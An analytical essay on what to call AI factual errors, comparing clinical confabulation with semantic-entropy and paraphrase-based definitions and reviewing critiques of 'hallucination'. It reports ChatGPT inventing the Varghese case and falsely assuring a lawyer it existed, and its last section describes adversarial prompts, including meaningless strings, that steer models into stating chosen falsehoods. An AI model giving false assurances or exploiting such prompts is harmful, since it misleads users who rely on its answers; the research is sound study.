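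*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day and had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory loss that follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). He was in a London hospital in the early 2000s but gave the year as 1976. After about ten weeks in the hospital, he told an interviewer that he had arrived two days earlier. He said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because the brother had emigrated, although the brother visited every week. He also said he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster, but the marriage had taken place long before.

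C's IQ was 90, close to the 101 estimated for him before the illness, but his recall of a short story was in the lowest 2%. A brain scan showed marked shrinkage of the frontal lobes, and Kopelman attributes the confabulation's persistence to that damage.

Clinicians use the term "confabulation" for actions as well as statements. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* defines confabulations as statements or actions that are "unintentionally incongruous" with a person's history, background, and present and future situation. The word "unintentionally" distinguishes confabulation from lying. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with frontal damage who had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. When someone asked how he could already have four children, he replied that they were adopted. They were his biological children,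 but he believed both answers.

Doctors have long distinguished two forms of confabulation. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, in 1901 Bonhoeffer separated spontaneous, dream-like confabulation from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. Kopelman later introduced the terms used today, "provoked" for confabulation in reply to a direct question and "spontaneous" for confabulation that occurs without a prompt. Healthy people sometimes produce the provoked kind. In Korsakoff patients, spontaneous confabulation usually fades within nine months to three years, but Kopelman found that the provoked kind persisted in half of his cases.

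Some confabulations come from real memories that are out of date, rather than from filling a gap. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a burst aneurysm, who believed she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. People like her typically have damage in or near one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Schnider showed such patients a series of pictures and asked them to point out repeats. He then showed the same series again and asked only for repeats within the second showing. Other patients with amnesia did about as well as before, but these patients increasingly chose pictures they had seen only in the first showing. Schnider concludes that a healthy brain filters out memories that do not belong to the present, and that this filter had failed in these patients.

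*False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that clinicians do not agree on the causes, classification or even definition of confabulation. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that some confabulations accurately describe what happened, and so rejects the usual requirement that they be false.

A chatbot's errors are most like provoked confabulation, because a chatbot normally produces text only in reply to a prompt. Henry's second answer also resembles one in *Mata*, where ChatGPT invented the *Varghese* decision and then falsely stated that legal databases carried it. But C's test results limit the comparison. On a standard set of questions, he gave 11 confabulated answers about episodes in his own life, while healthy people gave none. On general knowledge he gave 2, fewer than the healthy average of 5. Invented court decisions are errors of general knowledge, where C did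 no worse than healthy people, although another of Kopelman's patients did confabulate there.

### Earlier uses in neural-network research

Neural-network researchers used "confabulation" well before modern chatbots. In the 1990s Stephen Thaler simulated damage to artificial neural networks and found that they produced patterns matching nothing they had learned. He called these patterns confabulations and used other networks to pick out the useful ones, as a way to generate inventions. Like Mjolsness's "hallucination" of fingerprints, this was a deliberate technique.

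Robert Hecht-Nielsen gave the word a broader meaning in 2005. In his theory, confabulation is a basic step in reasoning in which possible conclusions compete and the one most expected in the given context wins. This resembles the way a language model predicts the next word, but Hecht-Nielsen was describing how reasoning normally works, and his term did not imply an error.

### NIST's broad definition

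The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation as a risk and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. It also counts output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts an earlier statement in the same context.

These additions make the term very broad. A summary that adds a true date the source article doesn't support could count as a departure from the input, and a confident arithmetic error counts as false content. The resulting definition is close to the widest definitions of hallucination, and NIST treats "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for the same thing.

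According to a footnote, some people who commented on the draft objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" partly because these names attribute human characteristics to software, which can itself mislead users. The footnote does not apply this objection to "confabulation", although that word is the name of a symptom in human patients.

NIST attributes confabulation to the design of generative models, which approximate the statistical distribution of their training data. This process can produce both true and false statements. In one of NIST's examples, a confabulated summary of patient records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. NIST also warns that invented reasoning and citations can make a wrong answer look well supported. It considers falsehood mainly a problem for text, because people often want images, audio and video to depict things that never happened.

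### Answers that change for no good reason

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" much more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices among likely next words.

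Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on the mutated protein KRAS G12C. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, "G12C", and sometimes the incorrect answer, "G12D". They exclude from confabulation errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a misconception, false statements that it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. In their view, these have different causes, and grouping them all under "hallucination" is unhelpful.

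Their test for confabulation, semantic entropy, measures how widely a model's answers differ in meaning. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do for the capital of France. Another language model makes this judgement.
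3. Find the probability *p* of each meaning by adding up the probabilities of the answers in its group. If the model's probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose that six of ten answers about sotorasib mean G12C and four mean G12D. Using shares, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673.

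The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to ln 10 (about 2.303), when all ten mean different things. The tester groups answers by meaning because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. If the tester counted wordings instead, ten answers that agreed but were worded differently would score 2.303.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They measured how often each method rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal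 state.

They also applied a version of the method to biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 little-known people. They split the text into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Claims were more likely to be false when GPT-4 answered their questions inconsistently, and the method identified false claims better than the two alternatives they tried.

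The method can group answers incorrectly. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". These answers are compatible, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation.

The main results measure how well the method detects all wrong answers, not just confabulations, and these include consistent mistakes that semantic entropy cannot reveal. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the figures as a lower limit on how well it detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a principal kind of error, since a method aimed at them beat methods that can detect other mistakes too. The inference is plausible but indirect, and the models date from 2023.

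The later paper *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* adopts this meaning, describing confabulations as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers that a model gives when it lacks the knowledge to support one.

### Answers that stay wrong

In their October 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues take the opposite behaviour, getting every equivalent version of a question wrong, as the sign of a confabulation. They conclude that the knowledge is then probably missing or out of reach, which they consider close to the clinical meaning of the term. If the model gets any version right, they call the error a "semantic illusion".

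The second name comes from psychology. The question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" leads many people to answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

To label an error, a tester varies the wording, the instructions and the decoding settings, which control how randomly the program chooses words. None of the changes may add a hint. If the model answers the original question correctly, there is no error to label. Otherwise, the tester applies these rules in order:

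- If any version gets a correct answer, the error is a semantic illusion.
- If no version gets a correct answer but at least one gets an expression of uncertainty, such as "I don't know", the label is expressed uncertainty, which is not a hallucination.
- If every version gets a wrong answer without any expression of uncertainty, the error is a confabulation.

Kim and colleagues used 30 paraphrases of each question, up to four instructions and five decoding settings. They found that about ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels, which had an agreement of about 0.8 with the labels from all 30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. More paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because one correct answer is enough to make an error a semantic illusion. The measured number of confabulations is therefore an upper limit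 on the errors that no rewording would correct.

The rules do not quite match the principle that a hallucination is a confident error. If a model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, the case counts as a semantic illusion, and so as a hallucination. But a confident false answer counts as expressed uncertainty if the model replies "I don't know" to even one other version of the question and answers no version correctly.

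A more serious difficulty is that Kim and colleagues treat one correct answer as evidence that the knowledge is accessible, but a model could guess correctly. Suppose it chooses at random between G12C and G12D on each try. Its chance of missing the right answer in ten independent tries is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so under the rules it would almost always qualify as having accessible knowledge that it lacks. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases gave no hints, but this does not rule out guessing. Guessing is less of a concern for questions with thousands of possible answers. Even so, for a typical semantic illusion, one of their two main models answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly, and the other 13%.

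### A re-test of 14 methods

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They ran the methods on two fairly small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, with factual questions and no supporting documents. The methods received only the original questions, without the paraphrases or labels.

The labels depended heavily on whether the instruction invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. One of the four instructions did, and the other three asked only for a short answer. The table compares the labels with and without that invitation and gives average results for the seven methods that use signs of uncertainty to detect hallucinations.

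| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the invitation** | | | |
| Share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by detectors | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Corrected after detection | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| **With the invitation** | | | |
| Share of errors | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected after detection | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

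When the prompt invited the model to express uncertainty, it did so in most cases where it had previously confabulated. The detectors missed about half of the remaining confabulations, though results varied widely between methods. They gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucinations. A detector could therefore score well mainly by flagging questions on which the model can already be prompted to express doubt.

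Methods that read uncertainty from the model's wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that examined the model's internal state did best on confabulations. Only methods that used outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%.

Errors that survive every paraphrase are unsurprisingly hard to correct, since the labelling selects the hardest questions. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never received the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that do not use rewording. The result is therefore more than a restatement of the definition, but it does not show that confabulations and semantic illusions have different causes. Differences in question difficulty alone could produce much the same gap.

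### What other researchers measure

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all about text and all with "hallucination" in the title. Of these, 35% define hallucination as a confident error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Only 25 papers acknowledge a difference between hallucination and uncertainty.

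The audit supports their advice to try rewording a question before adding outside knowledge. They list 48 papers as finding that fixing errors requires new knowledge or retraining, at least in part. Of these, 41 did not report testing whether the errors persisted after rewording, though the test may not have applied to some of them.

They then surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the new categories. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. Nineteen chose the difference between lacking knowledge and misapplying it as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations. This gives some support to the distinction Kim and colleagues want to draw, though the group was small. The survey did not test whether "confabulation" is a good name for one side of the distinction.

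### One question asked ten times

The conflict between the two research definitions shows up when a tester asks one question ten times. Suppose the question is what sotorasib targets, and the tester uses equivalent wordings and different random seeds. The first answer, to the original wording, is "G12D", which is wrong. The labels then depend on the full set of ten answers:

| The ten answers | Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
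|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × "G12D", 6 × "G12C" | 0.673 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| 10 × "G12D" | 0 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| 10 different wrong answers | 2.303 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| 9 × "G12D", 1 × "I don't know" | 0.325 | Probably not a confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

The first two rows have opposite labels. Yet Kim and colleagues write that "inconsistency across samples is exactly what defines" semantic illusions, which is very close to what Farquhar and colleagues mean by a confabulation. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, is an author of both papers, but the 2026 paper does not cite the 2024 one.

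The labels reflect a disagreement about what a mixture of right and wrong answers shows. Farquhar and colleagues take arbitrary variation as a sign that the model lacks knowledge, while Kim and colleagues take the correct answers as a sign that the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. Ten answers are not enough to settle this, because a model that is guessing and a model with unreliable access to a fact can produce the same mixture.

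Clinical usage also does not settle whether the term should cover only answers that vary. The patient C wrongly named Richard Nixon as US president at one point and Jimmy Carter at another, and he insisted that Margaret Thatcher was still prime minister. Clinicians count both the changing answer and the fixed one as confabulation.

Anyone choosing a remedy needs to know which meaning applies. A developer who installs semantic entropy as a "confabulation detector" might assume that it catches confabulations in the 2026 sense. But if a model answered "G12D" every time, the score would be zero, which would suggest no confabulation. Similarly, if a model gave the outdated answer that Tokyo was the latest Olympic host however the question was worded, Kim and colleagues would call that a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would not.

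The court record alone is not enough to classify *Mata* under either definition. The false assurance Schwartz received about *Varghese* would be a confabulation only in the 2026 sense if ten attempts at his question had all produced it, and only in the 2024 sense if some had produced the correct answer.

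## Objections to the psychological words and the proposed replacements

Critics argue that "hallucination" implies perception, attributes a mind to software, stigmatises patients, and excuses the companies responsible. Many of them recommend "confabulation" instead, but some of the same objections apply to it.

### Perception

A hallucination is a sensory experience, and a chatbot has no senses. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, therefore argue that a language model cannot mistake a false perception for a real one and is simply "making things up". Benning (2023), in *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, adds that none of these falsehoods come from misperceiving the user's prompt. This is true of *Mata*, where ChatGPT's replies addressed what Schwartz had asked, but less clearly true of a model that answers a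 question it was asked to translate, an error that Huang and colleagues also count as a hallucination.

The objection is weaker for an image classifier, which does receive a stimulus. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about speech recognition. They prefer "confabulation" for chatbots but find "hallucination" more fitting for Whisper, an OpenAI program that turns recorded speech into text. Whisper sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording is silent or the speaker is unclear. People who hear voices are also more likely than others to hear words in ambiguous sounds. De Boer and colleagues stress that the likeness is functional, because Whisper computes probable text and does not experience sound.

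By that reasoning, the classifier that labeled white noise "horse" was hallucinating. The skier photograph fits the term less well, because it gave the classifier a strong signal, which LabSix had deliberately altered. Smith and colleagues, however, define perceiving as becoming consciously aware of a sensory input. On that definition, neither a classifier nor a chatbot perceives anything, so the objection applies to both.

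The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that some theories treat a human hallucination as a departure from normal perception, but a language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. Similarly, a classifier computes "dog" for the image of skiers the same way it computes a correct label.

### A mind in the software

The computer scientist Mary Shaw has called the current use of "hallucination" appalling because it "anthropomorphizes the software". Murray Shanahan, another computer scientist, argues that such words encourage users and researchers to attribute cognitive processes to systems that complete statistical patterns. In Undark (2023), Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu thought such language sustains an old misconception that AI works much like a human brain. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Why "Hallucination"?* takes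 up their argument and recommends Clippy, the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, as a better model. That comparison understates what AI can do, since Clippy could only offer prepared tips.

The same objection applies to "confabulation". Hatem, Simmons and Thornton explain in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* (2023) that they first proposed "AI confabulations" in a letter answering an article by the physician Teva Brender. Brender agreed that "hallucinations" should go, but replied that "confabulations" would also make the software sound alive. They accepted the point and switched to "AI misinformation". Smith and colleagues, by contrast, list as an advantage that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness. Yet they define it as producing a false memory without meaning to deceive, and people ordinarily attribute both memory and intention to minds.

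This objection applies fully to classifiers. It counts against saying that an attacker "fooled" a classifier or that the classifier "sees" something people don't. Taken strictly, it would also rule out "machine learning" and "computer memory", although few people seem to be misled by those terms. A more useful test is whether a word leads people to expect the wrong things.

Hicks and colleagues propose such a test. Someone who believes a chatbot is hallucinating its sources will expect the problem to go away once engineers connect the chatbot to real sources, and they report that attempts to do so had failed. Their examples date from 2023. In the later re-test by Kim and colleagues, outside knowledge corrected some confabulations, so the expectation was partly right.

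### Stigma

Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo published an editorial on the term "hallucination" in Schizophrenia Bulletin in 2023. According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they consider it imprecise and potentially stigmatising. Annette Gerstenberg reached a similar view in a paper on the word's history, which the University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025) summarises. Hatem and colleagues agree, as does Benning.

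If calling a chatbot's false citation a hallucination harms people with schizophrenia, then using the word for a classifier's wrong label harms them too. Benning recommends "confabulation" partly to avoid stigma, but that is also a clinical term, and he does not explain why patients who confabulate need less protection. Neither he nor Hatem and colleagues offer evidence that the AI usage has changed anyone's attitude to patients. Hatem and colleagues also object that "hallucination" stigmatises AI systems, which seems inconsistent with their wish to avoid attributing lifelike characteristics to software.

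### Responsibility

An article from United Nations University argues that the word "hallucination" "lets developers and companies off the hook" by presenting an engineering fault as a human-like quirk, and that the metaphor distracts from real causes, such as incomplete or biased training data and the lack of reliable fact-checking. Förster and Skop go further, asserting that technology companies use the metaphor to deflect responsibility. The journalist Benj Edwards, who favours "confabulation", has raised the same concern about blaming the model.

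Courts have not simply accepted that excuse. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its support chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. But OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement, but the judge ruled that he had not shown negligence or actual malice. These cases were decided on legal duties and proof, so the choice of word probably affects public opinion more than liability.

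When someone attacks a classifier, the attacker shares the blame with the classifier's maker. Calling the "dog" label a hallucination leaves out both LabSix's attack and the weakness in Google's service. "Adversarial misclassification" at least refers to an adversary, although it could also make the maker's share of the fault easier to overlook. If a classifier mislabels an unaltered photograph, there is no attacker, and the objection applies as it does to chatbots.

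### What each replacement commits its user to

The proposed terms imply different explanations of what went wrong, and most were designed for text. The last column shows how well each term fits the skiers example.

| Term | What its user has to accept | Does it fit the "dog" label? |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The system filled a gap with a false account, without intent to deceive | Poorly: the classifier labeled the original photograph correctly |
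| Fabrication | The system made up the content | No: "dog" was already on its list |
| AI misinformation | The output is false information | Yes, but it gives no cause |
| Hasty generalization | The system drew too broad a conclusion from limited evidence | Fairly well, if it relied on a pattern that usually accompanies dogs |
| Bullshit | The output was produced with indifference to truth | Poorly: engineers trained the classifier to match correct labels |
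| Delusion | The system holds a fixed false belief | No: changing the picture changed the label |
| Mirage | A real process created a misleading appearance | Partly, but people looking at the picture still see skiers |
| Undesirable output | Somebody did not want the output | For Google, yes; LabSix wanted it |

"Confabulation" describes the *Varghese* decision well. Benning notes that confabulations can be sparse or elaborate, and a chatbot's tend to be elaborate. He also distinguishes confabulation from amnesia, in which a person loses a memory and does not fill the gap. A chatbot's reply of "I don't know" would be closer to amnesia.

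Smith and colleagues use "confabulation" to draw an analogy with the brain as well as to describe the errors. They associate confabulation with damage to the right hemisphere, which leaves the left to produce confident but unrealistic accounts. They compare language models to an unchecked left hemisphere, and a human reviewer to the missing right one. Having a doctor check a chatbot's advice is sensible, but the case for it does not depend on brain anatomy. De Boer and colleagues make a more modest comparison based on observable behaviour, mainly filling gaps and producing a coherent story. They say the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

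"Confabulation" also leaves out many errors. De Boer and colleagues do not count a falsehood that a model repeats from faulty training data, because they consider the model misinformed. They do count the answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although it was Noah who took them. Kim and colleagues instead use that answer as their model for the semantic illusion, a category they contrast with confabulation. They keep "hallucination" as the general term because they think "confabulation" covers only one type of error.

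Readers need no medical knowledge to understand "fabrication". It suits invented citations but not an arithmetic slip or an outdated fact. It can also suggest deliberate invention, as in a fabricated alibi. "AI misinformation" avoids that suggestion, because misinformation can be unintentional, but it does not distinguish between a model that invents a falsehood and one that repeats somebody else's.

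Østergaard and Nielbo suggest naming particular faults of reasoning, such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization". They argue that more specific labels would help researchers understand how errors arise and make models more reliable. But someone has to identify the fault before naming it. A lawyer can discover that *Varghese* doesn't exist without learning what inference, if any, produced the citation.

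"Delusion" describes ChatGPT's later insistence that *Varghese* was real better than it describes the original invention. It also assumes the most about the model's psychology, because it requires the model to have beliefs.

Anna Mills and Nate Angell proposed "mirage", which they presented in an interview on The Tech Humanist Show (2025) as a metaphor that encourages critical thinking without making the technology seem almost sentient. A mirage is a physical effect: bent light can make a dry road look wet, and the traveller makes the mistake of believing there is water. The term therefore doesn't imply that the machine has a mind. However, it shifts attention to the user's judgement, which could excuse the makers just as "hallucination" is said to.

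Emily Bender and Nanna Inie criticised anthropomorphic language about AI in January 2026 and later suggested "undesirable output". This term implies the least of the proposed replacements, but it covers far more than falsehoods. Insults and accurate instructions for a crime are also undesirable, and a true answer can be undesirable to someone who hoped for a different one. The term works as a general category for complaints, but it can't replace a term for false or unsupported content.

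Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" even as metaphors, because they think the human mind is the wrong thing to compare chatbots with. They use "mistakes" and "factually incorrect outputs" instead. Hicks and colleagues object even to "mistakes", because they reject any suggestion that a chatbot was trying to say something true.

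### The case for "bullshit"

Bergstrom and Ogbunu argued in April 2023 that ChatGPT was bullshitting, and Hicks and colleagues developed the idea in detail the following year. Both use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt says that bullshit "need not be false", in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is trying to do, as when a student pads an essay to sound well read.

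Hicks and colleagues divide bullshit into two kinds. Soft bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Their main argument, for the soft kind, runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey the truth.
3. If it has some, they come from its design, which aims at convincing, human-like text and not at accuracy.
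4. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth of what it produces.
5. Text produced with such indifference is bullshit.

They acknowledge that a rock is also indifferent to truth, but it does not produce sentences that look like assertions. Their argument for the hard kind is more tentative. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and if a function counts as an intention, the program intends to pass for something it is not. They accept that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

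The third premise is the most open to objection. Predicting the next word does not by itself reward truth, but developers have since added training meant to reduce misleading answers, as de Boer and colleagues describe. There is also evidence that models have internal signals of whether they have enough information to answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported circuits in its model Claude that make it decline questions by default. When the model has enough information, other activity suppresses those circuits and it answers. Some false answers arise when the circuits are suppressed by mistake, for example because the model recognises a person's name but has little information about that person. The relative success of internal-state methods in the re-test by Kim and colleagues also suggests that models have such signals.

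Whether this refutes the argument depends on what "indifferent" means. If it means that the output does not vary with whether the model has the relevant knowledge, the Anthropic findings count against the argument. The findings are irrelevant if it means that the model does not care about truth, and Hicks and colleagues already allow that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. But a pocket calculator doesn't care about truth either, and nobody calls its answers bullshit, presumably because its makers designed it to be accurate. Whether the word applies to a language model then depends on what its developers aim for, which can change from one model to the next.

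"Bullshit" is a poor replacement for "hallucination" because it does not distinguish errors from correct answers. Hicks and colleagues say that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right. On their account, a real precedent and the invented case *Varghese* would get the same label if ChatGPT supplied both, but a lawyer needs a word that separates them.

### How these differ from lying

On the traditional definition, a liar states something he believes to be false and intends the listener to believe it. A person who hallucinates, confabulates or has a delusion usually believes what he reports. A bullshitter may have no view about whether what he says is true. The word "fabrication" doesn't indicate whether the speaker believes what he says, since people can fabricate in order to lie.

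Showing that a language model lied about *Varghese* would require evidence that the model represented the case as invented and asserted it anyway in order to mislead, not just a false sentence. Farquhar and colleagues put "lies" in quotation marks even for false statements made in pursuit of a reward. If there was deception in the skiers example, it was LabSix deceiving the classifier.

### Surveys and the effect of wording

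Kim and colleagues report that 40.46% of respondents in an earlier survey of researchers preferred "fabrication". They attribute the figure to 2024 work by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes as an audit of 103 publications and a survey of 171 practitioners. The percentage cannot be a share of all 171 people, because 69 would be 40.35% and 70 would be 40.94%. Perhaps some people skipped the question, or the percentage counts answers instead of people. Venkit and colleagues also found that the proportion of papers explicitly defining "hallucination" had fallen steadily since 2021.

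In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants were familiar with the concept of hallucination, 68% said they had experienced hallucinations, and 14% were unsure. One participant described the experience as answers that were "inconsistent or simply wrong". This is broader than most of the research definitions, so users can evidently know the established term without knowing what kind of error it refers to.

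These surveys do not show whether a different word would change anyone's trust or assignment of blame. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that research has largely not measured how users perceive hallucinations. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) comes closer by testing how warnings affect people's responses to genuine answers and to answers with minor or major hallucinations, but it does not test the effect of the name for the error. Smith et al. and Hicks et al. both predict that better wording will improve public understanding, but they support this with argument, not experiment. A direct test would show several groups the same false answer, labelled for each group as a "hallucination", a "fabrication", a "mirage" or an "error", and then ask how far they would rely on the next answer and who was at fault.

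### The case for keeping "hallucination"

Ji and colleagues justified the word "hallucination" by analogy. A hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text is fluent and seems grounded in its source, so it is hard to spot at first glance. The analogy is imperfect because a clinical hallucination misleads the person who has it, whereas hallucinated text misleads the reader. But it does explain why the errors are dangerous, and it does not require the software to perceive anything.

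Smith and colleagues concede that "hallucination" is more widely understood and more evocative than "confabulation", and that it conveys the element of creation in a model's output. People also use biological metaphors, such as "computer virus", without taking them literally. If the word were replaced, readers would have to learn that papers on "hallucination" and papers using the new term concern the same errors. "Confabulation" would be an especially awkward replacement while researchers give it opposite meanings.

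This defence rests mostly on established usage, which is different for image classifiers. Specialists already call the error with the skiers an adversarial misclassification, a term that doesn't imply that the system has senses, beliefs or an illness. By the same reasoning, someone who keeps "hallucination" for chatbots because everyone knows the word has little reason to use it for this error.

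## Errors that fit both descriptions

LabSix's "dog" came from an altered photograph and a fixed list of labels, while ChatGPT composed *Varghese* freely in reply to an unaltered request. Researchers have recorded many errors that mix these features. Some programs write fluent falsehoods because someone altered the input, and some classifiers mislabel unaltered photographs.

### Translations that one extra word can derail

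Machine translation systems made errors of both kinds before chatbots did. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used "hallucinations" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". They provoked these errors by inserting a single word into a sentence that the system had translated reasonably well, and counted the new translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the old one. Later papers usually cite this work under the name of Katherine Lee, another of its authors.

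According to *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on the research, insertions made the system hallucinate on 73% of German test sentences when it always chose the likeliest next word, and on 48% when it compared several candidate translations. A small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, hallucinated about 15% of the time. The testers tried hundreds of insertions and needed only one to succeed, so the 73% is a worst-case figure.

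These errors fit the usual definitions of both terms. The translation has no support in the source, so it is a hallucination under the definition by Ji and colleagues. It also fits the prediction-change definition of an adversarial error, because the test compares the output for an altered input with the output for the original. The remedy was also similar to the one for adversarial errors. Adding altered sentences to the training data made hallucinations much rarer, but mainly for the kinds of insertion the system had trained on.

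In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) use "hallucination under perturbation" for an error that appears when someone changes the source text slightly, and "natural hallucination" for a severely inadequate translation of an unaltered source. In one of their natural examples, a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections was translated as a passage beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

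They also found evidence that the two have different causes. They suspected that memorisation causes hallucinations under perturbation. They trained ten models on different parts of a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs and measured how much better the models translated a sentence when it had been in their training data. They then inserted common words into the 100 most memorised sentences and into 100 random ones. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only 1 of the random ones. The gap was smaller, at 8 against 4, with the strictest measure of memorisation, which counts only exact matches with the reference translation.

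Researchers suspected that bad training data caused natural hallucinations. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the training data, in which the translation belonged to another sentence, and tested the resulting models on 21 German sentences. A model trained without the added pairs hallucinated on none of them. When each mismatched pair was different, the model hallucinated on 7. When the same few English sentences recurred as false translations, it hallucinated on 9, and 8 of those outputs were exact copies of sentences from the training data. Standard quality scores on ordinary test sentences barely changed, so a developer relying on those scores alone would have missed the problem.

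Small changes to the input are much less likely to make larger models hallucinate. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) added misspellings, capitalisation errors and extra words to English sentences and had five models, including ChatGPT, translate them into 31 languages. Each model's average hallucination rate on the altered sentences was below 0.3%, whether the language had little, moderate or plentiful training data. The rate of natural hallucinations, which occur on unaltered sentences, exceeded 10% for some language pairs. The two rates come from different tests. The perturbation test used only sentences that every model had translated acceptably, and it imitated ordinary typing mistakes rather than searching for the most damaging changes. Even so, ordinary users of these systems faced more risk from bad translations of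 normal sentences than from hallucinations triggered by typing mistakes.

### The claim that hallucinations are adversarial examples

In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) argue that hallucination in language models "may be another view of adversarial examples". They define a hallucination as a response that does not match the facts. Their subtitle, which calls hallucinations features rather than bugs, adapts the title of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues.

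Researchers collected common-sense questions that a model answered correctly, such as who founded Apple, and wrote a false answer to each. They then looked for prompts that would make the model give that answer. Some prompts changed only a few fragments of the original question. Others were strings of fragments that mean nothing to a person. People judged whether the model's reply matched the intended false answer.

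| Type of prompt | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly altered question | 92.31% | 53.85% |
| Meaningless string | 80.77% | 30.77% |

All four percentages are whole numbers of 26ths, which suggests that the test had only 26 questions. Both models are small by current standards.

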